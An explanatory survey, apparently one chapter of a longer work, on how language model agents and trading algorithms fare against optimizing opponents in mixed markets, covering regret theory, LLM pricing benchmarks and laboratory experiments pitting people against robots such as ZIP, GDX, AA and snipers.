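# How language model agents fare against optimizing algorithms in mixed markets

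## What a mixed market is and what it means to be exploited in one

A mixed market is a market in which different kinds of decision maker trade together: people, fixed programs, algorithms that learn from their own results, and language model agents. People and programs have shared stock exchanges for decades, but language model agents are newer. Such an agent is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that receives the state of a market and a goal in words, and may then post prices, offers or orders.

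Suppose a café owner lets such an agent buy her coffee beans every week, and the agent tends to settle halfway between the wholesaler's opening quote and its own first offer. The wholesaler uses a much simpler program, which tries different opening quotes, records the profit from each and gradually shifts towards the most profitable ones. After enough weeks the program will open high because that earns more, even though nothing in its code refers to language models or their habits. The café owner is the principal, the person who bears the gains and losses of the agent's trading. She may never notice the pattern, since each purchase on its own looks like an ordinary compromise.

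The wholesaler's program is an optimizing algorithm, which chooses actions by a fixed numerical rule meant to raise its profit. Whether such programs beat language model agents depends on the opponent, the market and how the principal has set up the agent. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and understanding it requires a little economics and some of the theory of learning in games.

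### Two kinds of market

In a continuous double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks whenever they like, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. In a market with four traders, for example, Ana will pay at most 10 for one unit and Ben at most 6. Carl can supply a unit at a cost of 3, and Dora at a cost of 7. These amounts are their limit prices, the most a buyer can pay or the least a seller can accept without a loss.

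Carl opens with an ask of 9 and Ana with a bid of 4. Ben bids 5.5, so Ana has to bid more than that. Dora asks 7.5, so Carl has to ask less. After more bids and asks, Carl asks 6.8 and Ana accepts. Her surplus is 3.2 (her value minus the price) and his is 3.8 (the price minus his cost), for a total of 7. Ben and Dora don't trade, and shouldn't, because he will pay at most 6 and she needs at least 7. The competitive price is one at which supply meets demand, which here is any price between 6 and 7, because in that range there is one willing buyer and one willing seller.

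This market can go wrong in two ways. If Ana rushes and buys from Dora at 8, and Ben then buys from Carl at 5, the market wastes surplus, because the two trades produce a total of only 6 when a single trade between Ana and Carl would have produced 7. The second problem arises if Ana's agent accepts any ask below her limit, and Carl's program discovers this and holds out for 9.5. The right two people trade and the total surplus is still 7, but Ana keeps only 0.5 of it. A researcher who measured only the market's efficiency would miss this second problem.

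The other setting is price competition between firms, which economists call Bertrand competition. In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 1 to make, and customers will pay up to 2 and buy from the cheaper firm. If one firm charges 2, the other can take the whole market by charging 1.99. The first firm can then charge 1.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is near 1, where neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. In pricing games, the "competitive price" is this Nash equilibrium price of a single round. When the two products differ, the competitive price is somewhat above cost.

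Firms that compete every day can hold prices well above the competitive level if each expects that cutting its price today will lead its rivals to cut theirs tomorrow. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games allows outcomes anywhere from near the competitive price to near the monopoly price, and does not predict which one a given pair of sellers will reach. The outcome depends on how each seller chooses its prices.

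### What the rival may be running

Some optimizing algorithms are simple rules. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete against sellers that followed such rules. Each of these sellers started at $3 above cost, raised its margin for a customer by $0.50 to $1.50 after a sale, lowered it by $0.25 to $0.75 after losing one, and always kept a margin of at least $1. The ZIP and GD robots that traded against people in laboratory markets are more refined algorithms of the same kind.

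A best-response program computes the action that earns the most given what the other participants are doing now. When goods are identical and the rival's price is visible, that usually means pricing one step below the rival, as long as the price still covers cost. The calculation requires information about demand and covers only the current round.

A bandit learner learns only from the profits of the actions it has tried. Exp3, a standard example, chooses its price at random, favouring prices that have earned more. If it had a one-in-twenty chance of choosing a price, it multiplies the resulting profit by twenty, so that its estimates for rarely tried prices are right on average. Its drawback is that it must keep trying prices that look bad.

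A full-information learner can work out what every possible action would have earned. A firm that sees its rival's price and knows demand can do this for each price on its list. The textbook method is exponential weights, which raises the weight of each price according to what it earned or would have earned.

The extra information helps a learner a lot. With ten possible prices and 10,000 rounds, the guarantees in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) limit the average loss, compared with the best single price, to at most about 3% of the maximum payoff for exponential weights and about 13% for Exp3. In the simulations of Bichler and colleagues, two full-information learners selling identical goods settled near the competitive price within 10,000 periods, while markets made up only of bandit and reinforcement learners needed a median of 600,000. A shop that reprices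 once a day would take 27 years to complete 10,000 periods, so in many real markets the opponent will still be learning for as long as anyone observes it.

Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, which might be the two prices from the last round. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the profit it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. Because this sum includes future profits, a Q-learner can learn that cutting its price now leads to a price war later. In simulations, pairs of identical Q-learners have kept prices above the competitive level, although this result is sensitive to how much they explore and to the details of the market.

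### Three measures that studies confuse

An agent is exploited when an opponent earns more at the agent's expense by using a regularity in the agent's behavior. Studies of language models in markets rarely measure this directly. They report one of three quantities, which can lead to different conclusions.

The easiest measure of exploitation to compute is the agent's share of joint profit. A second is the agent's shortfall, which is how much more it would have earned by best responding to what the opponent actually did. The third is the opponent's fitted gain, which is how much more the opponent earns with a strategy tailored to this agent than with a sensible strategy that ignores the agent's habits. Two invented cases show how much these measures can differ.

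| Case | Agent earns | Rival earns | Agent's best reply would have earned | Rival's untailored strategy would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has lower costs | 30 | 70 | 31 | 70 |
| Rival has found a habit | 50 | 50 | 60 | 35 |

An agent's share of the joint profit doesn't show whether it has been exploited. Against the low-cost rival, the agent earns 30% of the joint profit and nobody has exploited it. When the rival has found one of the agent's habits, the two split the profit evenly, but the rival earns 15 more than it would without knowing the habit. If the agent would have earned more than 50 against the untailored strategy, it has been exploited.

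The benchmark of Ahmed and colleagues illustrates the shortfall. One language model competed with three of the rule-based sellers described above for 24 customers whose tastes were hidden from it, over about 79 rounds. The researchers compared its profit with that of an oracle given every customer's tastes, which makes the most profitable winning offer against the rivals' actual offers. The best of eleven leading models captured less than a third of the oracle's profit. Part of the gap came from sales that the model lost but could have won at a profit, and part from sales that it won too cheaply. The shortfall is bad for the principal, but it is not exploitation, because the rival sellers followed a simple margin rule that had no representation of the agent and was not tailored to it.

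The shortfall is also flawed because it holds the opponent's play fixed, whereas real opponents react. In this benchmark, a stronger agent forces rival sellers to cut their margins, which lowers the most the agent could earn. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also recomputed the oracle against a median level of competition across all the models.

The fitted gain comes closest to the definition of exploitation, but it takes the most work to measure because somebody has to build the tailored opponent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this for small games of cooperation and division in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained models for their own reward alone, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns it reward. The trained models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that cooperated too readily at its low thinking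 setting. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an opponent can also steer how a language model agent learns, though only for one small model in games where each player has two actions. Failing to find a tailored strategy is only weak evidence that an agent can't be exploited, since a better search might have found one.

High prices do not show who is exploiting whom either. Hartline describes markets in which one seller commits to a high price, the others respond with medium-high prices, and all the sellers end up better off than under competition. The followers may well earn more than the leader, so the leader would look exploited if judged by its share of the profit. But it has gained too, at the customers' expense. An outsider also cannot tell this leader from a seller who posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good one. Identifying exploitation requires comparing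 what each seller earned with what it would have earned otherwise.

### Exploiting an opponent that learns

The theory of exploitation is most developed for opponents that learn, and its basic quantity is regret. Write $u_t(a)$ for what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the action actually taken. External regret per round, over $T$ rounds, is

$$R_T = \max_a \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\bigr)$$

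Regret is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned over the same history than the player's actual choices did. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee still leaves a large gap in the algorithm's protection.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 1. It accepts in the first round, and after that whenever accepting has produced a net gain so far. The seller charges 0 for 50 rounds, then 2 for 50 rounds. The buyer gains 50 in the first half, then loses 1 per round in the second. Its running total stays positive until the last round, so it keeps accepting and finishes with 0. Always accepting or always refusing would also have earned 0, so the buyer has no regret. Yet a policy of refusing any price above 1 would have kept the 50. Regret doesn't include this loss because it compares the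 buyer only with single fixed actions, and that policy accepts in some rounds and refuses in others.

The example is a rescaled part of a larger one in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* by Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017). The paper argues that such a buyer is not simply a fool, because in its model the buyer learns the price only after bidding and cannot tell whether a run of expensive rounds will continue or is an anomaly. Many standard learning algorithms behave in much the same way.

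The seller has collected 100. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what a player gets by committing to a strategy first and letting the other side best respond. A seller who commits to a price of 1, or just below it to break the tie, sells in every round and also collects 100, so the trick has earned the seller no more than an open commitment would have. The three measures differ again, with the buyer's share at zero, the shortfall at 50, and the fitted gain over a plain posted price at zero. A more careful buyer could not have counted on getting the 50, because a seller facing such a buyer would have had no reason to give away the first fifty items.

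Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out when an optimizer can do better than this. They consider two players with finitely many actions, and assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning never better than some mixture of its others. The optimizer can then get an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, if the game is long enough. It cannot get more than that value if the game is constant-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss) or if the learner has only two actions. The learner in the example above could only accept or refuse, which is why the seller could not get more than 100.

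With three actions, the optimizer can exceed the ceiling. The learner has to be "mean-based", meaning it almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind the best total. Exponential weights and the usual variants of Exp3 are mean-based. Deng and colleagues use the following game, where each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's, and ε is a small positive number.

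| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. The best it can get by commitment is 0. Suppose instead that it plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner plays mostly Left, which earns slightly more than zero, while the running total for Middle falls by 1 a round. After the optimizer switches to Bottom, the total for Left soon falls below zero and the learner moves to Right, whose total is exactly zero. Middle is now the best response, but its total is so far below zero that it needs the entire second half to recover. While the learner plays Right, the optimizer earns 2 a round, which averages about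 1 over the whole game. The learner again ends with almost no external regret.

Swap regret detects the mistake by comparing, for each action, what the learner earned in the rounds when it played that action with what another action would have earned in the same rounds. In the rounds where the learner played Right, Middle would have earned 1 instead of 0, so the swap regret is large. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, by running one copy for each action and scoring each copy only on the rounds that belong to it. As Hartline explains, such a learner starts a new tally when it switches to Right, and Middle immediately looks attractive in that tally.

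Against a learner with no swap regret, the optimizer gets no more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, that action is close to a best response to the optimizer's average play within each group, so the optimizer cannot earn much more there than it could by committing to that average. Since this is true of every group, the Stackelberg value also limits the optimizer's average payoff over all rounds. With only two actions, low external regret already implies low swap regret, which explains the two-action ceiling.

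The theorem's guarantee applies only in the long run, though. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the optimizer can earn 0.5 per round even when the agent's swap regret is only 0.005 per round. An agent that trades a few hundred times may never get its regret close to low enough for the guarantee to apply.

Braverman and colleagues study one seller and one buyer whose value for the item changes at random from round to round. The seller knows the distribution of values. Suppose the value is 1/4 half of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 1/2. The seller earns 1/4 per round by committing to the best fixed price. If the buyer is mean-based, the seller can do better by giving the item away for the first half of the game and charging 1 in the second, which earns an average of 1/3 per round. With a more elaborate menu of bids,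 the seller can get arbitrarily close to 1/2, the item's entire average value to the buyer.

That extreme result requires an auction that can lead the buyer to bid above its value. If the buyer never does so, the seller can still beat the best fixed price by lowering its minimum price over time (7/24 per round in the same example), but it can no longer always take everything. Braverman and colleagues also construct a no-regret algorithm that limits the seller to the revenue of the best fixed price. A buyer using it compares its results with those it would have had from every fixed bid and from playing as if its value were lower. In the example, a buyer with value 1/2 would notice that the buyer with value 1/4 had stopped paying much earlier.

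Later work has found settings where having no swap regret is not enough. When players hold private information, stricter versions of swap regret are needed, one of which appears in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022). The problem is harder still with several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers independent sellers facing the owner of their marketplace, and shows that the owner may be able to manipulate them jointly even when each one has no swap regret. The paper constructs algorithms that prevent this, but all the sellers have to adopt them, and the algorithms must solve for a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is impractical in general. By contrast, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) supports the use of no-swap-regret algorithms. It proves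 that if a learner's swap regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, there is some optimizer against which any no-swap-regret algorithm would have done strictly better.

### Whether language models have regret

A language model has no guarantee of low regret, but we can measure its regret. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* for GPT-4, GPT-4o and some weaker models, all now old. In the main tests, the model read the full history of losses for every action and chose the probability of playing each one in the next round. The prompt did not mention regret. Regret mostly grew more slowly than the number of rounds, both on random, steadily trending and periodic losses and in repeated games with up to four players. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than the standard no-regret algorithms.

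GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both failed on two harder loss sequences, where the researchers could not rule out regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In one sequence, the better of two actions alternated, with some noise added. In the other, the losses were set after the model gave its probabilities, with a loss of 10 on whichever action the model favored and 0 on the other. On a third sequence, which alternated for a while and then settled down, GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms when given the raw history but did much worse than them when given only a summary.

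The models' explanations of their own choices are perhaps more worrying than the failures. The models mostly described adding up or averaging past rewards and then randomizing a little, which is close to a known mean-based algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader. These explanations may not reflect what the models compute. If they do, low external regret should not reassure a principal much, because a learner can have low external regret and still be one that a patient seller can lure with free items and then overcharge.

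Evidence since then is mixed and mostly less favorable. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) summarizes studies from 2024 and 2025 in which off-the-shelf models explored poorly without outside help and coped badly with changing conditions. It proposes training models directly to reduce swap regret, but its analysis covers only a very small network.

In the market run by Ahmed and colleagues, the better models beat simple learning algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 2,976 dollars at its best setting, against 1,426 for Thompson sampling, a bandit method. But nine of the 21 model configurations earned less than Thompson sampling, even though the models could see the winning offers and the bandit learned only whether it had won. Partway through the game, half the customers changed their tastes without notice. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had improved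 fastest until then, were among the worst at adapting. Their win rates fell by 19 percentage points on average and did not recover. An agent that relied too heavily on old totals would behave like this, though the benchmark does not establish that as the cause.

Part of the shortfall may arise after the model has worked out what its opponent is doing. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical readouts on the internal activations of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) while the models played repeated games, poker and a hidden-identity game. In four of five tests, the readouts were more accurate than the models' own answers about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or private card. Acting optimally on the readouts would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. These are fairly small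 models, and frontier systems may use such information more reliably. For the models tested, though, more information about a rival would not by itself have closed the gap, and writing the readouts into the prompt did not consistently raise their payoffs.

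## People against trading robots in laboratory markets

Researchers were putting people and trading programs in the same market long before language models could trade. In these experiments, volunteers, usually students, sit at terminals and trade in a continuous double auction where some of the other traders are programs, which this literature calls robots. Because the researcher assigns the limit prices, she can calculate what every trader should have earned, which nobody can do for a real exchange.

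She usually measures performance by efficiency. A market's efficiency is the surplus its traders realize as a percentage of the most they could have realized. The efficiency of a trader, or a group of traders, is their profit as a percentage of what they would have made if every trade had happened at the competitive price.

### Random bidders and the limits of efficiency

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs. Sunder doubted press reports that blamed the 1987 stock market crash on program trading, and had started a course on the subject. According to Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues in *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, a challenge from his students led him and Gode to write a trader with no strategy. Each buyer bids a random amount between zero and its limit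 price, and each seller asks a random amount between its cost and some upper bound. When two quotes cross, they trade at the price of the earlier quote. These traders have no memory and don't try to make a profit, yet their markets reached about 99% efficiency, close to what people achieve.

The market of Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora shows how this can happen. Nobody can trade at a loss, so every trade adds some surplus. Ana has the highest limit price and Carl the lowest cost, so their random quotes are the most likely to cross. A trade between them realizes all the available surplus, whatever the price.

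Profit dispersion is a better guide than efficiency to whether some traders do badly, because efficiency does not reflect how traders split the surplus. Profit dispersion measures how far individual profits lie from what each trader would have earned at the competitive price. The random traders did differ from people on this measure, according to Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review by a University of Bristol team for the UK government.

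One of that team, Dave Cliff, had shown in 1997 that random traders settle near the competitive price only if the supply and demand curves have certain shapes, as Gode and Sunder's did. If one curve is much steeper than the other, the traders miss that price. Cliff then looked for the least intelligence that would fix this. He wrote the resulting program, Zero-Intelligence Plus (ZIP), as an academic exercise and did not intend it to beat people.

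### How the robots choose a price

A ZIP robot has a limit price and a profit margin. A seller with a cost of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks $2.20, and a buyer with the same limit and margin bids $1.80. After each market event, the robot calculates whether to change its margin and by how much. If a trade occurs at $2.50, a seller asking $2.20 has been asking too little, so it raises its margin. It lowers its margin if a trade occurs at $2.10, or if a rival seller's cheaper offer is not accepted. Buyers follow the same rules in reverse.

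A standard learning rule sets the size of the change by closing a fixed fraction of the gap between the robot's price and the price it has just seen. With a fraction of 0.3, a trade at $2.50 moves the seller's ask from $2.20 to $2.29, a margin of 14.5%. The full program also adds some random noise and some momentum from earlier changes. The laboratory versions have a timer as well. If nothing happens for a while, the robot moves its price towards the best quote on the other side, which turns out to cost it money.

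The GD robot, which Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut published in 1998, estimates the chance that a quote will succeed. For a buyer considering a bid of $p$, the estimate is

$$f(p)=\frac{\text{accepted bids at or below } p \;+\; \text{asks at or below } p}{\text{accepted bids at or below } p \;+\; \text{asks at or below } p \;+\; \text{rejected bids at or above } p}$$

The robot estimates the probability $f(p)$ that a bid at price $p$ will be accepted. Accepted bids below $p$ raise the estimate, because a higher bid would presumably have succeeded too. Asks below $p$ also raise it, because somebody was willing to sell for less. Rejected bids above $p$ lower it. The robot then picks the price with the highest expected gain, which is $f(p)$ times the difference between its limit price and $p$.

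Suppose a GD buyer has a limit price of 90, and its record of recent quotes contains the following (the numbers are invented).

| Price | Accepted bids at this price | Asks at this price | Rejected bids at this price | Estimated chance | Gain if accepted | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1/7 | 25 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4/7 | 20 | 11.4 |
| 75 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8/9 | 15 | 13.3 |
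| 80 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |

At 70, for example, there are three accepted bids and one ask at or below that price, and three rejected bids at or above it, which gives 4/7. Of these four prices the robot bids 75. (The real program also interpolates between them.)

GD treats each quote as if it were the last. GDX, an extension that Gerald Tesauro and Jonathan Bredin published at IBM in 2002, also takes into account what the robot could earn later. If it has $m$ units left to trade and $n$ chances to quote, the value of its position is

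$$V(m,n)=\max_p\Bigl\{f(p)\bigl[\,l_m-p+\gamma V(m-1,n-1)\bigr]+\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)\,\gamma V(m,n-1)\Bigr\}$$

where $l_m$ is the limit price of the current unit and $\gamma$ discounts later profits. Give the buyer in the table one unit to buy, two chances and a $\gamma$ of 0.9. Its last chance is worth 13.3, as before, so failing now still leaves it with something worth 12. A bid of 75 is then worth 13.3 plus one-ninth of 12, or 14.7. A bid of 70 is worth 11.4 plus three-sevenths of 12, or 16.6. GDX bids 70 where GD would have bid 75.

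### Six people and six robots

Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) at IBM ran the first contest between people and these robots, reported in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*. Each market had six people and six robots, with three buyers and three sellers of each kind. Four experiments used a modified GD robot and two used ZIP. People earned about 20% less surplus than the robots. The team had not expected this, because markets with only people and markets with only robots had both come close to perfect efficiency. Prices also took longer to converge in the mixed markets.

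Part of the robots' advantage was speed. They were quicker to accept a badly priced offer, and they more often held the best standing quote when someone else placed a badly priced order. The IBM paper predicted that machine superiority in such auctions could be worth billions of dollars a year, and newspapers around the world reported the prediction. As far as the Bristol researchers could find, nobody repeated the experiment for almost a decade.

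In De Luca and Cliff's *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* (2011), people and robots traded on a few thousand dollars' worth of netbooks. Each session had six people and six robots, and lasted ten rounds of three minutes. Each trader had 13 units to buy or sell per round, and each robot had the same limit prices as one of the people. Every two rounds the researchers shifted all the limit prices, which moved the competitive price. The people were volunteers with no professional trading experience. Each received £20, and the two best received bonuses of £40 and £20.

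| Session | Robot | Robots' efficiency | People's efficiency | Robots' profit lead | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZIP | 101.0% | 96.5% | 5% | 98.7% |
| 2 | ZIP | 103.7% | 93.1% | 11% | 98.4% |
| 3 | GDX | 105.5% | 78.9% | 36% | 92.3% |
| 4 | GDX | 107.4% | 80.9% | 35% | 94.3% |

A whole market can't exceed 100% efficiency, so when the robots do, the extra has to come from the people. In the third session, people ended up 21 points below what they would have earned at the competitive price, while the robots ended up only 5.5 points above, so nobody received the other three-quarters of what the people lost. GDX earned more for its owner than ZIP did, but the market as a whole was less efficient with GDX. Patience may be the reason, since the average trade came 69 seconds into a round with GDX and 45 seconds in with ZIP, and units still held at the end of a round were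 worth nothing. De Luca and Cliff concluded that ZIP is better suited to working alongside people, and GDX to competing against them.

A robot can have a larger lead over people without making the market less efficient. In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (2011), the same researchers tested a newer robot called Adaptive-Aggressive, or AA, running three sessions for each kind of robot. AA keeps a short-term estimate of how eagerly it should trade and a slower-changing estimate of where the market is heading. Its average lead over people was 27%, against 23% for GDX and 9% for ZIP, yet AA and ZIP markets were equally efficient, at 97.8%. Some AA robots held back while prices settled early in a round, when people sold for too little or paid too much.

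One volunteer tried to do the same. He was a seller in a session where prices started low, and he waited for them to rise. This might have worked if all the human sellers had done it, because the robots would have used up their profitable units first. But the others kept underselling, and by the time he started to trade, most of the buyers who would pay a good price had gone.

I would not read too much into the exact percentages, with two or three sessions for each robot and novices on the other side.

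The robots' lead also depended on the set-up. In later Bristol experiments, traders received their units gradually instead of all at the start of a round, and Foresight reports that the robots were no longer clearly ahead. AA's reputation has also suffered from tests between robots. For *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* (2019), Cliff ran more than 3.4 million simulated sessions. Once supply and demand changed continuously, AA lost to plain ZIP and even to a program that only improves the best standing price by a cent. Cliff suspects that AA's designer had built it for the simplified laboratory market, perhaps without noticing.

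### Speed traps

Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023), in *Speed traps*, tested ZIP against people in a wider range of markets, with 746 students in Wuhan. Their fast ZIP robots could change a quote about once a second and their slow ones about once every five seconds. In markets with three people and three fast robots on each side, they reproduced only half of the IBM result. Robot buyers earned more than human buyers (30% of the total surplus against 25%), but robot sellers earned less than human sellers (20% against 24%), so robots and people earned almost the same overall.

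The robots did far worse when they made up one whole side of the market. The table gives the share of the possible surplus that went to one side, depending on who traded on that side. The other side was always made up of people.

| Side of the market | People | Slow ZIP | Fast ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers facing six buyers | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Six buyers facing six sellers | 50% | 53% | 17% |
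| Two sellers facing six buyers | 61% | 62% | 25% |
| One seller facing six buyers | 76% | 86% | 33% |
| Six buyers facing one seller | 18% | 17% | 2% |

A fast robot that does not trade soon improves its offer. When several fast robots are on the same side of the market, they all do this and move the price against themselves, while the people on the other side only have to wait. In the worst case for the robots, a single human seller faced six fast robot buyers and sold nearly every unit at close to the highest price the buyer could pay. That market was 98.9% efficient, compared with 94.5% with people on both sides, even though the robots received almost none of the gains from trade. Efficiency alone therefore does not show how well the robots did.

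Traders didn't need special skill to beat the fast robots. When Peng and colleagues replaced the people with slow ZIP robots in simulations, the slow robots usually took most of the surplus too. The fast robots recovered a little over the eight rounds, but not nearly enough to catch up. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of speed, because only the fast robots reacted to rejected quotes. Still, Gjerstad had found something similar with GD robots in 2007. In his markets, patient robots earned the most, followed by impatient ones and then people.

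An agent that acts more often may just concede more often on its principal's behalf. An opponent can profit from this without modeling the agent, much as the wholesaler's program could profit from the café owner's agent by trying different opening quotes.

People also tended to lose less than robots when prices collapsed in an experiment by Todd Feldman and Daniel Friedman (2010), described by Bao and colleagues. People and robots traded a risky asset, and the robots kept adjusting their holdings to seek a higher payoff. People sold faster after taking a loss, but on average they earned less than the robots, and they made small markets less stable.

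In another study in the survey, by Chung-Ching Tai and colleagues (2018), one person at a time traded in a market full of robots. People earned more among sophisticated, adaptive robots, including ZIP and GD, than among random bidders. People with a larger working memory earned more, especially in the more complicated markets.

### The sniper

In the early 1990s the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, held a tournament for programs that trade in a double auction, with $10,000 in prize money. Researchers entered 30 programs, some of which used statistical forecasts or machine learning. The winner, by Todd Kaplan, was one of the simplest. It posted no quotes of its own while the others bargained. If a trade was profitable enough, it accepted the best quote on the other side when the gap between bid and ask had become small, when the price was better than any in the previous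 round, or when time was running out.

Kaplan's sniper relies on other traders' bids and asks to move the price to a reasonable level before it trades. In a market made up only of snipers, there are no quotes or trades until time has almost run out, and then there is a burst of trades at prices that may be far from the competitive one. In later simulations by Paul Brewer and Anmol Ratan, market efficiency and the snipers' profits changed sharply once snipers made up a fifth of the traders.

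ZIP can benefit from other robots in a similar way. *Exploring Assignment-Adaptive (ASAD) Trading Agents* describes a robot, ASAD, that responds to changes in its own trading instructions. Markets with only ASAD robots recovered from shocks faster than ZIP markets. In mixed markets, ZIP earned more, apparently because ASAD's quotes gave away information that ZIP used. Winning a tournament is therefore weak evidence of how a program will do after its rivals have copied it or changed.

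### Robots built to take advantage of speed

ZIP, GD and the sniper are general-purpose traders, but other laboratory robots have a narrower purpose. The most informative experiment on these measured who ended up with the gains. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023), eight traders exchanged shares in 20 rounds of 100 seconds each. A share was worth either 20 or 80, and an announcement around the middle of each round revealed which. Five of the traders received an extra 10 for each share they held at the end, so trade could create value by moving shares to them. One trader, with three times the usual endowment, was a person in some markets and a robot in others.

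The first robot acted as a market maker, always offering both to buy and to sell. It quoted prices within five units of the expected value and undercut competitors as long as it still made a profit. The market realized 60% of the possible gains from trade when this robot was the large trader, compared with 35% when a person was. The robot kept almost all of the improvement, so the seven people earned about as much as they had without it.

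The second robot posted no quotes and accepted any that were profitable. Suppose someone offers to buy a share for 50, and the announcement then reveals that it is worth 20. The robot sells to him at 50 before he can cancel, so he loses 30, or 20 if he is one of the five who value shares more highly. In the second after an announcement, these markets had about 2.5 more trades than markets without a robot, and nearly all the extra trades were of this kind.

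The market realized 43% of the possible gains, which was not reliably different from 35%, but the seven people together lost 86 units. Corgnet and colleagues put this at 2% of their payoffs, which makes the loss sound smaller than it was because payoffs include the cash and shares people started with. Trade could be expected to add at most 200 units for everyone together.

This comes closer to exploitation than anything in the IBM or Bristol sessions. The robot profits from people's habit of leaving old quotes in place when news is due, and the markets without a robot show what people would have earned otherwise. Over the rounds, people learned to leave fewer such quotes. But the second robot made 49% more profit than the market maker, so a firm choosing between them would have had good reason to pick the one that hurt people. Both robots made prices more accurate and less volatile, so neither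 measure would have revealed which robot hurt people.

One remedy is to change the market so that being a few milliseconds faster doesn't matter. Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas (2020) let people choose between market-making and sniping programs. When the market collected orders and cleared them together at short intervals, fewer people chose to snipe, and participants spent less on speed.

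Speed can also raise a robot's profit without helping anyone else. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Martin Angerer and colleagues in which people traded two nearly identical assets, one of which paid a fixed amount more than the other. A robot practiced arbitrage, buying whichever asset was too cheap and selling the other. This brought the two prices into line, and people did not earn significantly less than without the robot. A slower version improved the market about as much but earned only a fraction of the profit. Arbitrage does not always improve prices. In an experiment by Thomas Rietz, a robot kept the sum of two prices correct while each price moved further from its true value.

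Berger, DeSantis and Porter (2020) tested a robot that traded ahead of other people's orders. If two sellers were asking 100 and 101 and a buyer sent an order to buy at the best price, the robot bought at 100 and resold to her at 100.9, so she paid 0.9 more than she would have without the robot. Trading volume went up.

Manipulation has received less study. Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2009) wrote a robot that bought 10 of the 24 shares in a market by repeatedly outbidding everyone, and then sold them. When the shares' true value was low, this kept their price too high, even though a third of the traders knew the true value. The robot usually lost money, but Veiga and Vorsatz had not designed it to make a profit. A modified version in 2010 earned a positive payoff on average. Neither result shows how much a manipulator designed for profit could make.

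### What people do when they know about the robots

Some traders on real exchanges have engaged in spoofing, which means placing a large order they intend to cancel so that the price moves while they trade the other way. Sandrine Jacob Leal and Nobuyuki Hanaki (2018) told some volunteers that a spoofing robot might be in their market, and others that a helpful market-making robot might be. Both groups forecast higher and more variable prices than people who had heard nothing about robots, and waited longer before placing their first orders. The type of robot described made little difference.

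Announcements had different effects in other experiments. Mike Farjam and Oliver Kirchkamp (2018) told people that a robot might be present when there was none, and prices moved closer to the asset's true value. Angerer and colleagues made a similar announcement without describing the robot's strategy, and found no effect. Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt (2006) used a real arbitrage robot. Prices converged more slowly than in a market with no robot when they didn't disclose it, but faster when they did, because people bid more cautiously and closer to the true value. Disclosure can evidently help, though what people think the robot is doing probably matters as much as its presence.

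In the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, people knew that the large trader was a computer but not how it worked. Those who disliked robots made more mistakes and earned less than similar people in markets without a robot.

People readily let robots trade for them. Elena Asparouhova and colleagues (2020) let volunteers trade by hand or through simple programs whose target price they chose. Between 67% and 80% of trades involved a program. Volunteers who used programs earned no more than those who traded by hand, and price bubbles were just as common as in markets without programs.

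## Three trading episodes: Timber Hill, the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

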